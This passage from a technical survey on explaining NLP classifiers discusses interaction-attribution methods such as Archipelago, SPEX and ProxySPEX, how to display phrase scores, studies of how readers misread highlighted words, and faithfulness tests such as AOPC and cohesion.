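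In "not very good", the first step gives 14.6 for "not" and "good", 1.1 for "not" and "very", and 0.6 for "very" and "good". If we keep one pair, the groups are "not … good" with a score of −1.5 and "very" with a score of 0. These add up to −1.5 instead of −2 because "very" also interacts with the other group. If we keep two pairs, they merge into the whole text because they share "not". The score is then correct at −2, but it isn't attributed to any smaller group of words.

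Users will probably often have to choose between scores that add up to the output and groups small enough to be informative. Tsang and colleagues prove that the scores add up if no interactions remain between groups, but in a transformer almost every pair of words will interact slightly. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Archipelago as a baseline for explaining image classifiers, fixes the number of groups at five.

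Merging can also group words that have no joint effect. If "not" interacts with "good" and, separately, with "long", merging puts all three words in one group even if "good" and "long" do not interact.

Tsang and colleagues tested the pair search on four artificial functions with known interactions. Archipelago ranked the pairs perfectly on all four, while the other methods did little better than chance on three of them. But Tsang and colleagues designed those three functions around the contexts that Archipelago checks, so the result shows little about how well it finds interactions that appear only when some of the other words are present.

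They tested the group scores separately on a BERT classifier for SST. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and human phrase labels, using only the highest and lowest 10% of that method's scores.

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels |
|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.794 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.737 |
| Occlusion | 0.639 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 |
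| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 |

The two Shapley indices can still be good measures of interaction despite their low figures. "Bad" and "awful" are both negative, but their interaction can be positive because the second word lowers the sentiment score less when the review already contains the first. A human label describes the sentiment of the whole phrase, which Archipelago also scores.

Archipelago's lead over SOC is more surprising, since Jin and colleagues found that direct feed did clearly worse than SOC on BERT. They removed the other words from BERT's attention, while Tsang and colleagues replaced them with underscores. Jin and colleagues also evaluated all phrases, while Tsang and colleagues evaluated only those with each method's most extreme scores. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the results do not establish that Archipelago's scores are better in general.

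### Gradients for groups of words

Integrated directional gradients, the parse-tree method mentioned earlier, score a group with gradients instead of masks. The method works like integrated gradients, but it measures how quickly the output changes in the direction of the whole group's embeddings. It needs a differentiable classifier, access to the classifier's embeddings and gradients, and a suitable baseline. It also needs a list of groups to score, which comes from the parse tree, so it cannot discover unexpected pairs.

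Before any rescaling, the gradient in a group's direction is the sum, over the group's words, of each word's gradient multiplied by its distance from the baseline. Integrating it therefore gives the sum of the words' integrated gradients, which does not isolate the interaction between the words.

Integrated Hessians measure interactions between pairs of words using second derivatives, the rate at which one word's gradient changes as another word changes. The method fails on networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Baniecki and colleagues avoid second derivatives by recalculating an ordinary gradient score with different words masked. This still requires access to the model's internals, and it takes many runs of the model.

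### SPEX

Even checking every pair of words once takes too many runs of the classifier when a review has hundreds of words. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, finds important groups without testing them one by one. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", word-level methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX finds that the two words are positive together.

SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each group of words T:

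$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

S is the set of words that remain in the text. This is a Fourier transform, in which each group adds its coefficient if an even number of its words remain and subtracts it if an odd number remain. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the unweighted average interaction over all contexts. "Not … good" has a coefficient of −3.75 / 4 = −0.94.

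SPEX assumes *sparsity*, meaning that most of the 2ⁿ coefficients are close to zero. This holds fairly well in the small example, where the average output and the coefficients for "not" and "not … good" explain 93% of the variance in the eight outputs. Adding the coefficient for "good" raises this to 97%. The best possible sum of word scores explains only 61%. Kang and colleagues use this share of explained variance, R², as their main measure of accuracy.

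The method recovers the large coefficients as follows:

1. **Combine many groups in one total.** SPEX runs the classifier on a batch of 256 masks in which certain words always stay or disappear together. The masks cannot separate some groups, so the coefficients of those groups merge into one total. If "not" and "good" always disappear together, for example, their individual coefficients end up in the same total. With few large coefficients, most large totals contain only one of them. Kang and colleagues use three such batches with different random combinations.
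2. **Identify the group behind each total.** SPEX repeats each batch with a fixed set of words flipped, which removes the words that were present and restores those that were missing. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of words from its group. Flipping only "not" changes the sign for "not … good" but not for "good". After several such flips, the pattern of signs identifies the group. The flipped sets come from an error-correcting code used in digital communication, so SPEX can identify the group even if smaller coefficients have disturbed some of the signs.
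3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the totals in all three batches. This can leave another total with only one large coefficient, which SPEX then identifies. It stops when it finds no more.

The recovered coefficients predict the output for any mask, and closed-form formulas convert them into Shapley values or any of the pair indices above. Kang and colleagues chose experimental settings suited to groups of up to about five words.

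### How accurate SPEX is

Kang and colleagues explained a DistilBERT sentiment classifier's predictions on 20 reviews from each of eight length ranges. They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per review. The last column shows the best result from Faith-Banzhaf, a method related to Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally and must list every group up to a chosen size.

| Words in the review | Classifier runs for SPEX | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf |
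|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| 512–1,013 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 43,008 or more | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |

SPEX predicts the classifier's output clearly better than LIME at every text length, and the number of runs it needs grows slowly with length. But it has no advantage on very short texts. A 14-word sentence has only 16,384 subsets, so exact calculation takes fewer runs than the 21,504 that SPEX nominally requires, and it is more reliable.

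SHAP's R² fell from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17 on the longest. A negative R² means that the scores predict the classifier's output on masked texts worse than a constant would. This result is a weak argument against Shapley values, because they are meant to divide the output for the full text, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

The gains on question answering vary more. On HotpotQA, where a language model answers questions about several Wikipedia articles, the features are whole sentences. For inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX reached 0.63 and LIME 0.53. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, SPEX scored only slightly higher than the best word-level method for passages of 256 to 511 words, 0.48 to 0.44.

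SPEX also works with models that only return outputs. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model had to say whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, and 92.1% of its answers were wrong. They applied SPEX to the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" and found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", formed a group that favoured the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not test it by replacing those words.

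### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per text are too many for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by adding a second assumption, that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. If "not … very … good" has a large coefficient, for example, "not … good" probably has one too. ProxySPEX uses this structure in four steps:

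1. Run the model on random masks that keep each word with a probability of one half.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree repeatedly splits the masks by whether a word is present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. Optionally, re-estimate these coefficients with a regression on the original outputs, if this improves the predictions on held-out masks.

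To illustrate the third step with the "not very good" example, suppose a single tree splits on "not" and then on "good", and predicts the average output in each branch. It predicts 0 if both words are missing, −0.5 if only "not" is present, 2.5 if only "good" is present and −1.75 if both are. The coefficient for the pair is then (0 + 0.5 − 2.5 − 1.75) / 4 = −0.94, the same as before.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. For n words they used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the LASSO, a word-level regression that sets many scores to zero. Computing time fell by less than the number of runs did, to about a third of SPEX's on DistilBERT, because fitting the trees also takes time.

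The trees can miss groups whose words have no effect on average when considered separately. Suppose "never" and "fails" each lower the output by 1 when alone, but leave it unchanged when together. Averaged over the masks, neither word has any effect, so a first split on either one brings no improvement. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees perform poorly on artificial functions built from groups of five words without important subgroups. SPEX does not need smaller groups to be important, so it is the better choice when such combinations are likely and there is enough compute for the extra runs.

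### Testing the sparsity assumption

The results support the sparsity assumption better for short reviews than for long ones. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, SPEX explained 97% of the variance with an average of 209 coefficients. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found 82 coefficients and left 29% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many small interactions, which would contradict the assumption, or from a few large ones that SPEX failed to identify.

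Butler and colleagues' evidence for their second assumption has a similar limitation. They found that over 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from an important group were also important, but they took those groups from SPEX's own output. SPEX can only recover sparse functions, so this result provides little evidence about the interactions it misses.

Random masks can also make a classifier look simpler than it is. They remove about half the words, so a specific group of ten words stays intact in only about one mask in 1,024. If the output rises by 1 only when all ten are present, this effect has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a single word that raises the output by 1. A method can therefore miss the ten-word group and still have a high R², even if the group determines the label of the original text. SPEX and ProxySPEX also replace each removed word with an "unknown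 word" token, and a classifier may respond differently to hundreds of these than to a shorter text.

A user can test sparsity on sentences of up to 14 words by calculating all coefficients and counting how many are needed to explain, say, 95% of the variance. For longer texts, it is better to measure R² twice, once on masks that remove half the words and once on masks that remove only a few. If R² were high on the first set and low on the second, the explanation would describe fragments better than the actual review. Repeating the analysis with another replacement token shows which groups depend on the choice of token.

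Any pair that these methods find in a long text can be checked by running the classifier only four times: on the original text, with the first word removed, with the second removed, and with both removed. If this check shows no interaction between "not" and "good", the pair does not explain this prediction, though it may still matter in other contexts.

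## Displaying phrase scores to readers

Most readers see phrase scores as coloured text, although a list of numbers is enough to check one pair of words. The display determines which phrases readers can compare and how strong each score looks.

### Four displays of "not very good"

*Coloured words* are the simplest display. Each word gets a background colour for its score, which takes no extra space and keeps the text easy to read, but a phrase's own score can't be shown. If the colours show direct-feed scores, "good" is strongly positive (+2) and "not" faintly negative (−0.5), so a reader would expect a positive label, but the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 12%. Word Shapley values (−2.5, 0 and +0.5) make the text look negative, but don't show that "very good" scores +3 by itself.

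*Stacked rows* are the format that Singh and colleagues use for ACD. The words are in the bottom row, the phrases that grow from them are above, and the whole text is at the top. With direct-feed scores, the example looks like this:

```
whole text   [        not very good −2        ]
phrase                   [    very good +3    ]
words        [ not −0.5 ][ very  0 ][ good +2 ]
```

From bottom to top, the phrases become more positive, then turn negative when "not" is added. The display leaves out every phrase that the algorithm did not select, such as "not very". If neutral phrases are white, a gap in a row can look like one, so a border around each phrase helps. The display also doesn't show the interaction between the two parts, which is the whole phrase's score minus the scores of its parts (−2 − 3 + 0.5 = −4.5). Readers can't calculate this from colours alone, so the number is worth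 printing where the parts merge.

Jin and colleagues show SOC scores on a *coloured parse tree*, with a colour for every grammatical phrase. In one negative review, the tree makes the positive passage "a breath of fresh air" easy to find. The branches show which two parts form each phrase. However, a tree takes up more room than rows and can only show grammatical phrases. SOC scores would also make "very good" look strongly positive (2.55), even though it lowers the output in this sentence.

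HEDGE displays a text as successive splits. The top row shows the whole text, and each row below makes one more cut. For the example, the second row contains "not very" (−0.5) and "good" (+2), and the third contains the three words. Every row covers the entire text, and the order of the cuts is visible. Chen and colleagues use this display to compare two classifiers on a positive review that contains "not a bad". BERT labels the review correctly, and its display shows the phrase as a unit after the first cut. The LSTM gets the label wrong, and its display shows a negative "bad" but no joint effect for the phrase. The display omits any phrase that crosses an early cut, such as "very good".

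None of these formats suits groups of non-adjacent words, such as "not … good". A display can instead give each group its own row, colour only the words in the group, and join them with a line. This works for two or three groups, but the lines become hard to follow when there are more.

### Choosing the colour scale

Phrase scores can be positive or negative, so the scale needs two colours that meet at a neutral colour at zero. Some plotting programs instead stretch the colours from the lowest score to the highest, which puts the neutral colour at the midpoint. For word scores of −0.5, 0 and +2, the midpoint is 0.75, so the word that scored 0 would look clearly negative. Setting the limits at equal distances from zero, such as −3 and +3, prevents this.

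The limits of the colour scale can come from the sentence or from a larger set of texts. If they come from the sentence, its strongest phrase gets the full colour, however weak its score is. The table compares "not very good" with an invented neutral text, "it runs two hours".

| Phrase | Score | Colour strength, scaled per sentence | Colour strength, common limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very good" in "not very good" | +3 | 100% | 100% |
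| "not" in "not very good" | −0.5 | 17% | 17% |
| "two hours" in "it runs two hours" | −0.2 | 100% | 7% |
| "runs" in "it runs two hours" | +0.1 | 50% | 3% |

With per-sentence scaling, "two hours" looks as important as "very good" and six times as important as "not", even though "not" has a larger score than "two hours". A score of −0.2 only lowers a probability from 50% to 45%. A reader who looks at several such texts would conclude that running times strongly affect the classifier's predictions.

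A common scale is therefore the better default. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used one in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a study of how people read highlighted words. They gave the full colour to the largest SHAP value in their data, 0.405, and scaled all others accordingly. But a single extreme score can make everything else pale. If one phrase in the collection scores 12, "very good" drops to a quarter of the full colour. Capping the scale at a stated value and printing the number for any phrase beyond it avoids this problem.

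Per-sentence scaling is still useful for ranking the phrases of a single text, provided the legend gives the score shown in full colour. In a hierarchy, all the rows must share one scale, or the top row, which has only one score, would always appear in full colour. Scores from different methods may need separate scales. Chen and colleagues normalised the HEDGE and CD scores in a figure that compares the two methods, so its colours can't show which method gave a phrase the larger score.

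Printing the numbers as well lets readers see small differences and calculate interactions. One decimal place is usually enough. For SOC, where sampling produced a standard error of 0.3 in the earlier example, more digits would make the scores look more precise than they are.

### Saying what the colours mean

Published figures use conflicting colours for sentiment. Singh and colleagues' ACD figures show positive phrases in blue and negative ones in red, while Jin and colleagues' SOC figures do the reverse, so a reader who skips the captions can mistake negative phrases for positive ones and vice versa. Chen and colleagues use green for positive and red for negative, which many colour-blind readers cannot tell apart.

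The colours can also represent either sentiment or support for the prediction. When the classifier predicts "negative", "not very good" is evidence against "positive" but for the prediction. Jin and colleagues use red for positive sentiment in their film-review figures and for evidence supporting the predicted relation in their TACRED figures. A legend should therefore name the comparison in full, for example "blue: favours siblings over parents". HEDGE scores measure support for the predicted class, so a display that uses colour for sentiment must reverse their signs when the prediction is negative.

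When a classifier has more than two classes, colouring each phrase by a single signed score shows only one contrast between classes. A small grid shows several classes at once. The next table uses the scores from the invented relation classifier, after subtracting each phrase's average over the three classes to remove the part shared by all three.

| Phrase | Siblings | Parents | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
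| "a sister" | +2.3 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| "the family" | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| "was also there" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid clearly shows that "the family" supports two relations equally. If a coloured hierarchy replaces the list of phrases, every panel should use the same hierarchy, such as the one for the predicted class. Otherwise, ACD would show different phrases for each class.

### Long texts

Hierarchical displays quickly become too large. HEDGE's display has one row per word, and each row repeats the whole text, so a 40-word review takes up 40 rows and 1,600 words. For this reason, Singh and colleagues limited the film-review sentences in their user study to between five and twenty words. Chen and colleagues limited the phrases in their own study to five words because the highest-scoring phrases could be too long for people to use.

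For a review of several paragraphs, a two-level display is more practical. The first level colours whole sentences, and the reader opens the hierarchy of any sentence that looks interesting. Phrases with opposing scores can cancel out in a sentence's colour, so it helps to print the highest and lowest phrase scores beside each sentence.

### Whether the displays help people

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning. In one task, the students used explanations of two classifiers' predictions to pick the more accurate classifier. For film reviews, one classifier was the original LSTM, with 85.8% accuracy, and the other was a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled, with 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews, and each classifier was right about one of them, so the students couldn't choose the classifier that made fewer mistakes.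 For each of four methods (ACD, CD, integrated gradients and occlusion), they answered three questions on film reviews and three on each of two image datasets, 36 in total.

On film reviews, the students did better than guessing only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. The comparison with CD matters most for the display, because both methods use CD scores and only ACD arranges them in a hierarchy. The study was too small to settle that comparison. The students gave 33 answers per method on film reviews, and with so few answers, guessing would often produce anything from 33% to 67% correct. They also saw the same reviews with all four methods, so what they learned from one display could influence their answers to another.

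In a second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each one made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on film reviews (p < 0.005). Singh and colleagues asked students to write 1 for the explanation they trusted most, but in the published chart higher ranks are better. They presumably reversed the ranks before plotting them, though they don't mention it.

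Jin and colleagues repeated the ranking task with explanations of BERT's predictions on film reviews, but don't report how many people took part. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). All the methods used the same parse tree for each sentence, so the result compares their scores and doesn't show whether a tree is better than another display. For the TACRED ranking, where SCD came first, Jin and colleagues built the hierarchies automatically, so the displays may have differed in their phrases as well as their scores.

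To test HEDGE, Chen and colleagues had nine crowdworkers read 100 IMDB film reviews and guess the classifier's prediction from the highest-scoring word or phrase found by each method. The crowdworkers could also answer that they couldn't tell. For an LSTM, their guesses matched the prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD.

These percentages are weaker evidence for the explanations than they seem, because the crowdworkers also saw the review. The LSTM was 87% accurate on IMDB, so anyone who ignored the explanation and judged the review correctly would match its prediction about 87% of the time. The crowdworkers never saw a hierarchy, so the study tests HEDGE's choice of phrases but not its display. With BERT, the most accurate of the three classifiers in the study, HEDGE's figure fell to 75%. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between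 accuracy and interpretability, but the reason may simply be that five words are often too few to represent the evidence BERT uses from a wider context.

### Trust is not understanding

A trust ranking shows which explanation people find convincing. A program that ignored the classifier and coloured words using a dictionary of praise and complaints would produce sensible-looking pictures for most correctly classified reviews. People might well rank these pictures highly, although they contain no information about the classifier. Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions in their ranking task, so participants had no chance to show good judgement by losing trust in a wrong one.

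*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that written explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The study tested explanations in words, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coloured phrases, though *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which visual cues also inflated trust. The finding about inconsistencies is a reason to keep strange scores in a display, since they may be the reader's only warning that a prediction is wrong.

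A better study would include wrong predictions and measure whether people trust them less. It could also ask people to predict how the classifier will label an altered text. Someone who understands the stacked rows for "not very good" should predict that removing "not" makes the label positive, while someone who merely finds the picture plausible may not.

There is little recent evidence about displays of phrase scores in particular. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes seven scenarios, one of which uses a heatmap of the words in a biography that predict the person's occupation. Each scenario has a different task and a different kind of chart, so the study cannot separate the effect of the text display from the effect of the task.

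### How readers misread highlighted words

Even a correct display can give readers the wrong impression. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word in a shade of red that supposedly showed its importance to a sentiment classifier. The shades were random. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people read the colours as intended, only the shade should affect the ratings.

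The shade did have by far the largest effect, but several other properties mattered too:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise.
- **Sentence length.** The same shade received lower ratings in longer sentences.
- **Other words' colours.** A word seemed less important when more of the words around it were darker, so readers were comparing shades with each other instead of with a fixed scale.
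- **The reader's own opinion.** Words with a strong sentiment received higher ratings than their colour justified.
- **Practice.** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

Some participants also mistook very pale colours for no colour at all. One wrote, about a surname shown in a pale colour, that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, while the other effects appeared in only one or two of them.

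The last experiment also tested two remedies. Showing the scores as bars of equal width, separate from the text, removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors removed the effect of practice, but produced a new distortion related to word length.

Readers may not like bars, the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles into five types, with attention weights shown as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words. For systematic reviews, they rated the helpfulness of background colour 2.58 out of 5 on average, and that of bars 1.75. Bars also scored lowest for the other types with reported ratings. Background colour had the lowest average mental demand, 37 on a standard workload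 questionnaire, compared with 46 for plain text and 49 for bars. These averages are uncertain because the study had only five participants. Attention weights also have no sign and do not score phrases.

The experts found none of the highlighting very helpful, but they rated the model's predicted probability above 4 in every condition. The probability takes almost no space, so any display of phrase scores should include it.

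Neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to rate the importance of words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these workers, 64 saw words shaded at random and 36 saw shades based on SHAP values. With random shades, a strongly coloured word made a medium-shaded word after it seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". A strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase had the opposite effect. With SHAP values, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but within phrases the effect came from the word on the right.

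Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should stay at the level of single words. Giving "New York" one colour would at least stop its two words from influencing each other, but it could worsen the problem of coloured area. In the stacked rows, "not very good" takes up 13 characters and "good" only four, so the longer phrase may look more important than its score justifies. None of these studies tested this for phrases. Until one does, a sensible precaution is to put a short list of the main phrases beside the coloured text, with their scores as numbers and as bars that start from the same zero line.

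## Testing whether phrase scores are faithful to the model

People can trust an explanation that has little to do with the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

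*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to test. Scores are faithful with respect to a stated set of changes to the input if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. By this definition, direct feed's +3 and occlusion's −1.5 can both be faithful scores for "very good" in "not very good", because they predict the effects of different changes. A fair test of either score has to use the same comparison that the score is based on.

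### Agreement with human judgement

Much of the evidence for phrase scores is their correlation with SST phrase labels or with a linear model's coefficients. Murdoch and colleagues justify using the linear model by noting that people generally treat the coefficients of an accurate logistic regression as a gold standard for interpretability. But neither the labels nor the coefficients contain information about the network the scores are supposed to explain.

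Suppose an LSTM has not learned that "not bad" is mild praise, and outputs −2 for it. One method gives the phrase a score of −2 and another gives it +1. The second score agrees better with the positive human label, but the first correctly describes the LSTM, and is the one needed to debug it. Submitting the SST labels themselves as the explanation would give a correlation of 1 for every classifier, even an untrained one.

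Agreement with human labels is a weaker test of faithfulness when the classifier is less accurate. The LSTM that Jin and colleagues explained misclassified 18% of SST-2 sentences, and a faithful method should often contradict the human labels in those sentences. Using only correctly classified sentences helps, but a network can still reach the right label for the wrong reasons.

In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) distinguish how well a model captures the data from how well an explanation captures the model. But one of their checks, whether the highest-scoring SST phrases have the right sentiment, depends on both.

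Linear coefficients have a further weakness, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their three most important features. The figure was 87.6% when one model was tree-based and the other linear. These figures may not carry over to neural text classifiers, but they are a reason not to assume that models share an explanation because they agree on a prediction.

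### Deletion tests

A deletion test needs no human labels. It ranks the words by score, deletes the highest-scoring ones, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Chen and colleagues use two measures, averaged over N texts:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i)\big], \qquad \text{log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i)}{p(\hat y \mid x_i)}$$

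AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Here x_i is the original text, x̃_i is the text without its top words, and ŷ is the class predicted for the original. Chen and colleagues delete the top words to compute AOPC and replace them with padding tokens to compute log-odds. A faithful ranking should give a high AOPC and a low (strongly negative) log-odds score.

Suppose the predicted probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 in one text and from 0.90 to 0.85 in another. The falls are 0.35 and 0.05, so AOPC is 0.20. If padding gives the same probabilities, the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.46 and −0.06, and the log-odds score is their average, −0.26. Despite its name, this score doesn't use odds. It gives more weight to falls that end near zero. A fall from 0.55 to 0.20 also adds 0.35 to the AOPC sum, but the logarithm of its ratio is −1.01.

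The table shows results on SST after removing the top 20% of words.

| Method | BERT, AOPC | BERT, log-odds | LSTM, AOPC | LSTM, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 | 0.458 | −0.466 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 | 0.441 | −0.443 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.462 | −0.836 | 0.450 | −0.454 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | −0.765 | 0.360 | −0.361 |
| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 | 0.444 | −0.449 |
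| CD | – | – | 0.384 | −0.382 |

HEDGE comes first in every column, but its lead is small. A method's rank can also depend on the measure. Of the seven methods that Chen and colleagues compared, leave-one-out ranks second on BERT by AOPC but sixth by log-odds. They describe CD as the worst method for finding important words, which is true on IMDB, but KernelSHAP did worse on SST.

LIME's result on BERT is doubtful. LIME clearly outperformed HEDGE in the deletion test by Ju and colleagues, which also used BERT and SST-2, so differences between implementations probably affect these results more than differences between the methods.

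Chen and colleagues computed all these figures using single words from the bottom of HEDGE's hierarchy, where a word's score is the network's margin for that word alone. The results therefore support direct feed as a way to find important words, but they don't show whether phrase scores are faithful.

Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when only a few words were deleted, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because leave-one-out's criterion matches the evaluation measure. If the test deletes one word in the same way as leave-one-out, no other method can do better, because leave-one-out picks the word whose deletion lowers the predicted class's probability most.

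A phrase version of the test could delete the highest-scoring phrase and compare the fall in the model's output with the fall from deleting random phrases of the same length. This would measure occlusion, so direct feed's +3 for "very good" would count as an error. Keeping only the phrase would favour direct feed in the same way. These tests are most useful for methods such as CD, whose scores are not simply differences between two outputs.

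### Why AOPC cannot compare two models

Many studies delete the words one after another and average the resulting drops in the model's output. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) calls this average comprehensiveness when the highest-scoring words are deleted first, and sufficiency when the lowest-scoring words are deleted first. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate more faithful scores.

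Interactions between words affect these averages. In "not very good", leave-one-out ranks the words by their support for the negative label as "not", "good", "very", while Shapley values rank them "not", "very", "good". Both orders start by deleting "not", which lowers the probability of "negative" from 88% to 5%. Leave-one-out then deletes "good", leaving "very" and a probability of 50%. The Shapley order deletes "very", leaving "good" and a probability of 12%. The average fall is 0.53 for leave-one-out and 0.66 for Shapley values, so Shapley values score better. Yet leave-one-out correctly shows that deleting "good" from the full text weakens the negative label more than deleting "very" does.

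The highest possible AOPC also depends on the model. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, whose exact contributions are known:

| Contributions | Falls, largest feature first | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a better result because its model relies mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one real classifier and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. HEDGE's scores of 0.479 on BERT and 0.458 on the LSTM therefore don't show which network it explains better.

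They propose rescaling the measure by its lowest and highest possible values for each text and model:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

Both linear models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. The paper's formula appears to subtract the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as above. An exhaustive search for the two limits tries every order of deletion, so Edin and colleagues used it only on texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts, they kept only the best few partial orders at each step.

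Deletion tests are still common. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) uses them on classifiers from BERT to Llama-2, deleting either the most or the least relevant words first. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanations on ten measures, whose results sometimes conflict. For an LSTM on IMDB, LIME did better than feature ablation, a relative of leave-one-out, on the test that inserts the most important features (0.890 against 0.832, higher is better), but much worse on the test that deletes them (0.551 against 0.199, lower is better).

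### The cohesion score

The cohesion score tests phrases, unlike the deletion results. For each text, Chen and colleagues scatter the words of the most important phrase in 100 random ways and average the resulting drop in the predicted probability.

| Method and network | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
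| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

On the LSTM, HEDGE beats ACD by half a percentage point on SST and about one point on IMDB. Chen and colleagues interpret BERT's higher scores as evidence that it uses more context, but BERT may also react more strongly to scrambled text in general. Scattering a random phrase of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

The cohesion score measures sensitivity to word order, which is different from interaction. For example, a classifier could reverse the effect of "good" whenever "not" occurs anywhere in the text. The two words would interact strongly, but scattering them would not change the prediction, so the cohesion score would be zero.

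### Unnatural inputs and their remedies

Deleting a word may leave text unlike anything in the training data. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore requires, as a second condition in its definition of faithfulness, that the model's training covered the altered inputs. Ordinary deletion and masking usually don't meet this condition.

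One remedy is to delete the highest-scoring features from the training data and train a new model, as Sara Hooker and colleagues did in 2019. The new model has learned to handle the gaps, so a loss of accuracy shows that the deleted features were informative. However, the new model may use features that the original did not use, so the result is better evidence about the data than about any one of the original model's predictions.

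Another remedy is to replace the missing words with sampled ones. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, distinguish two ways to do this. The first samples words that fit the remaining text, which keeps the input natural. But in a glowing review, it may well replace "excellent" with "superb", so the output hardly changes and the word looks unimportant. The second samples words independently of the remaining text, which avoids this problem but may produce nonsense. Its defenders argue that removing a feature should break its connection to the others.

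A third remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts from the start. This satisfies the condition, but it has to be done before anyone needs an explanation.

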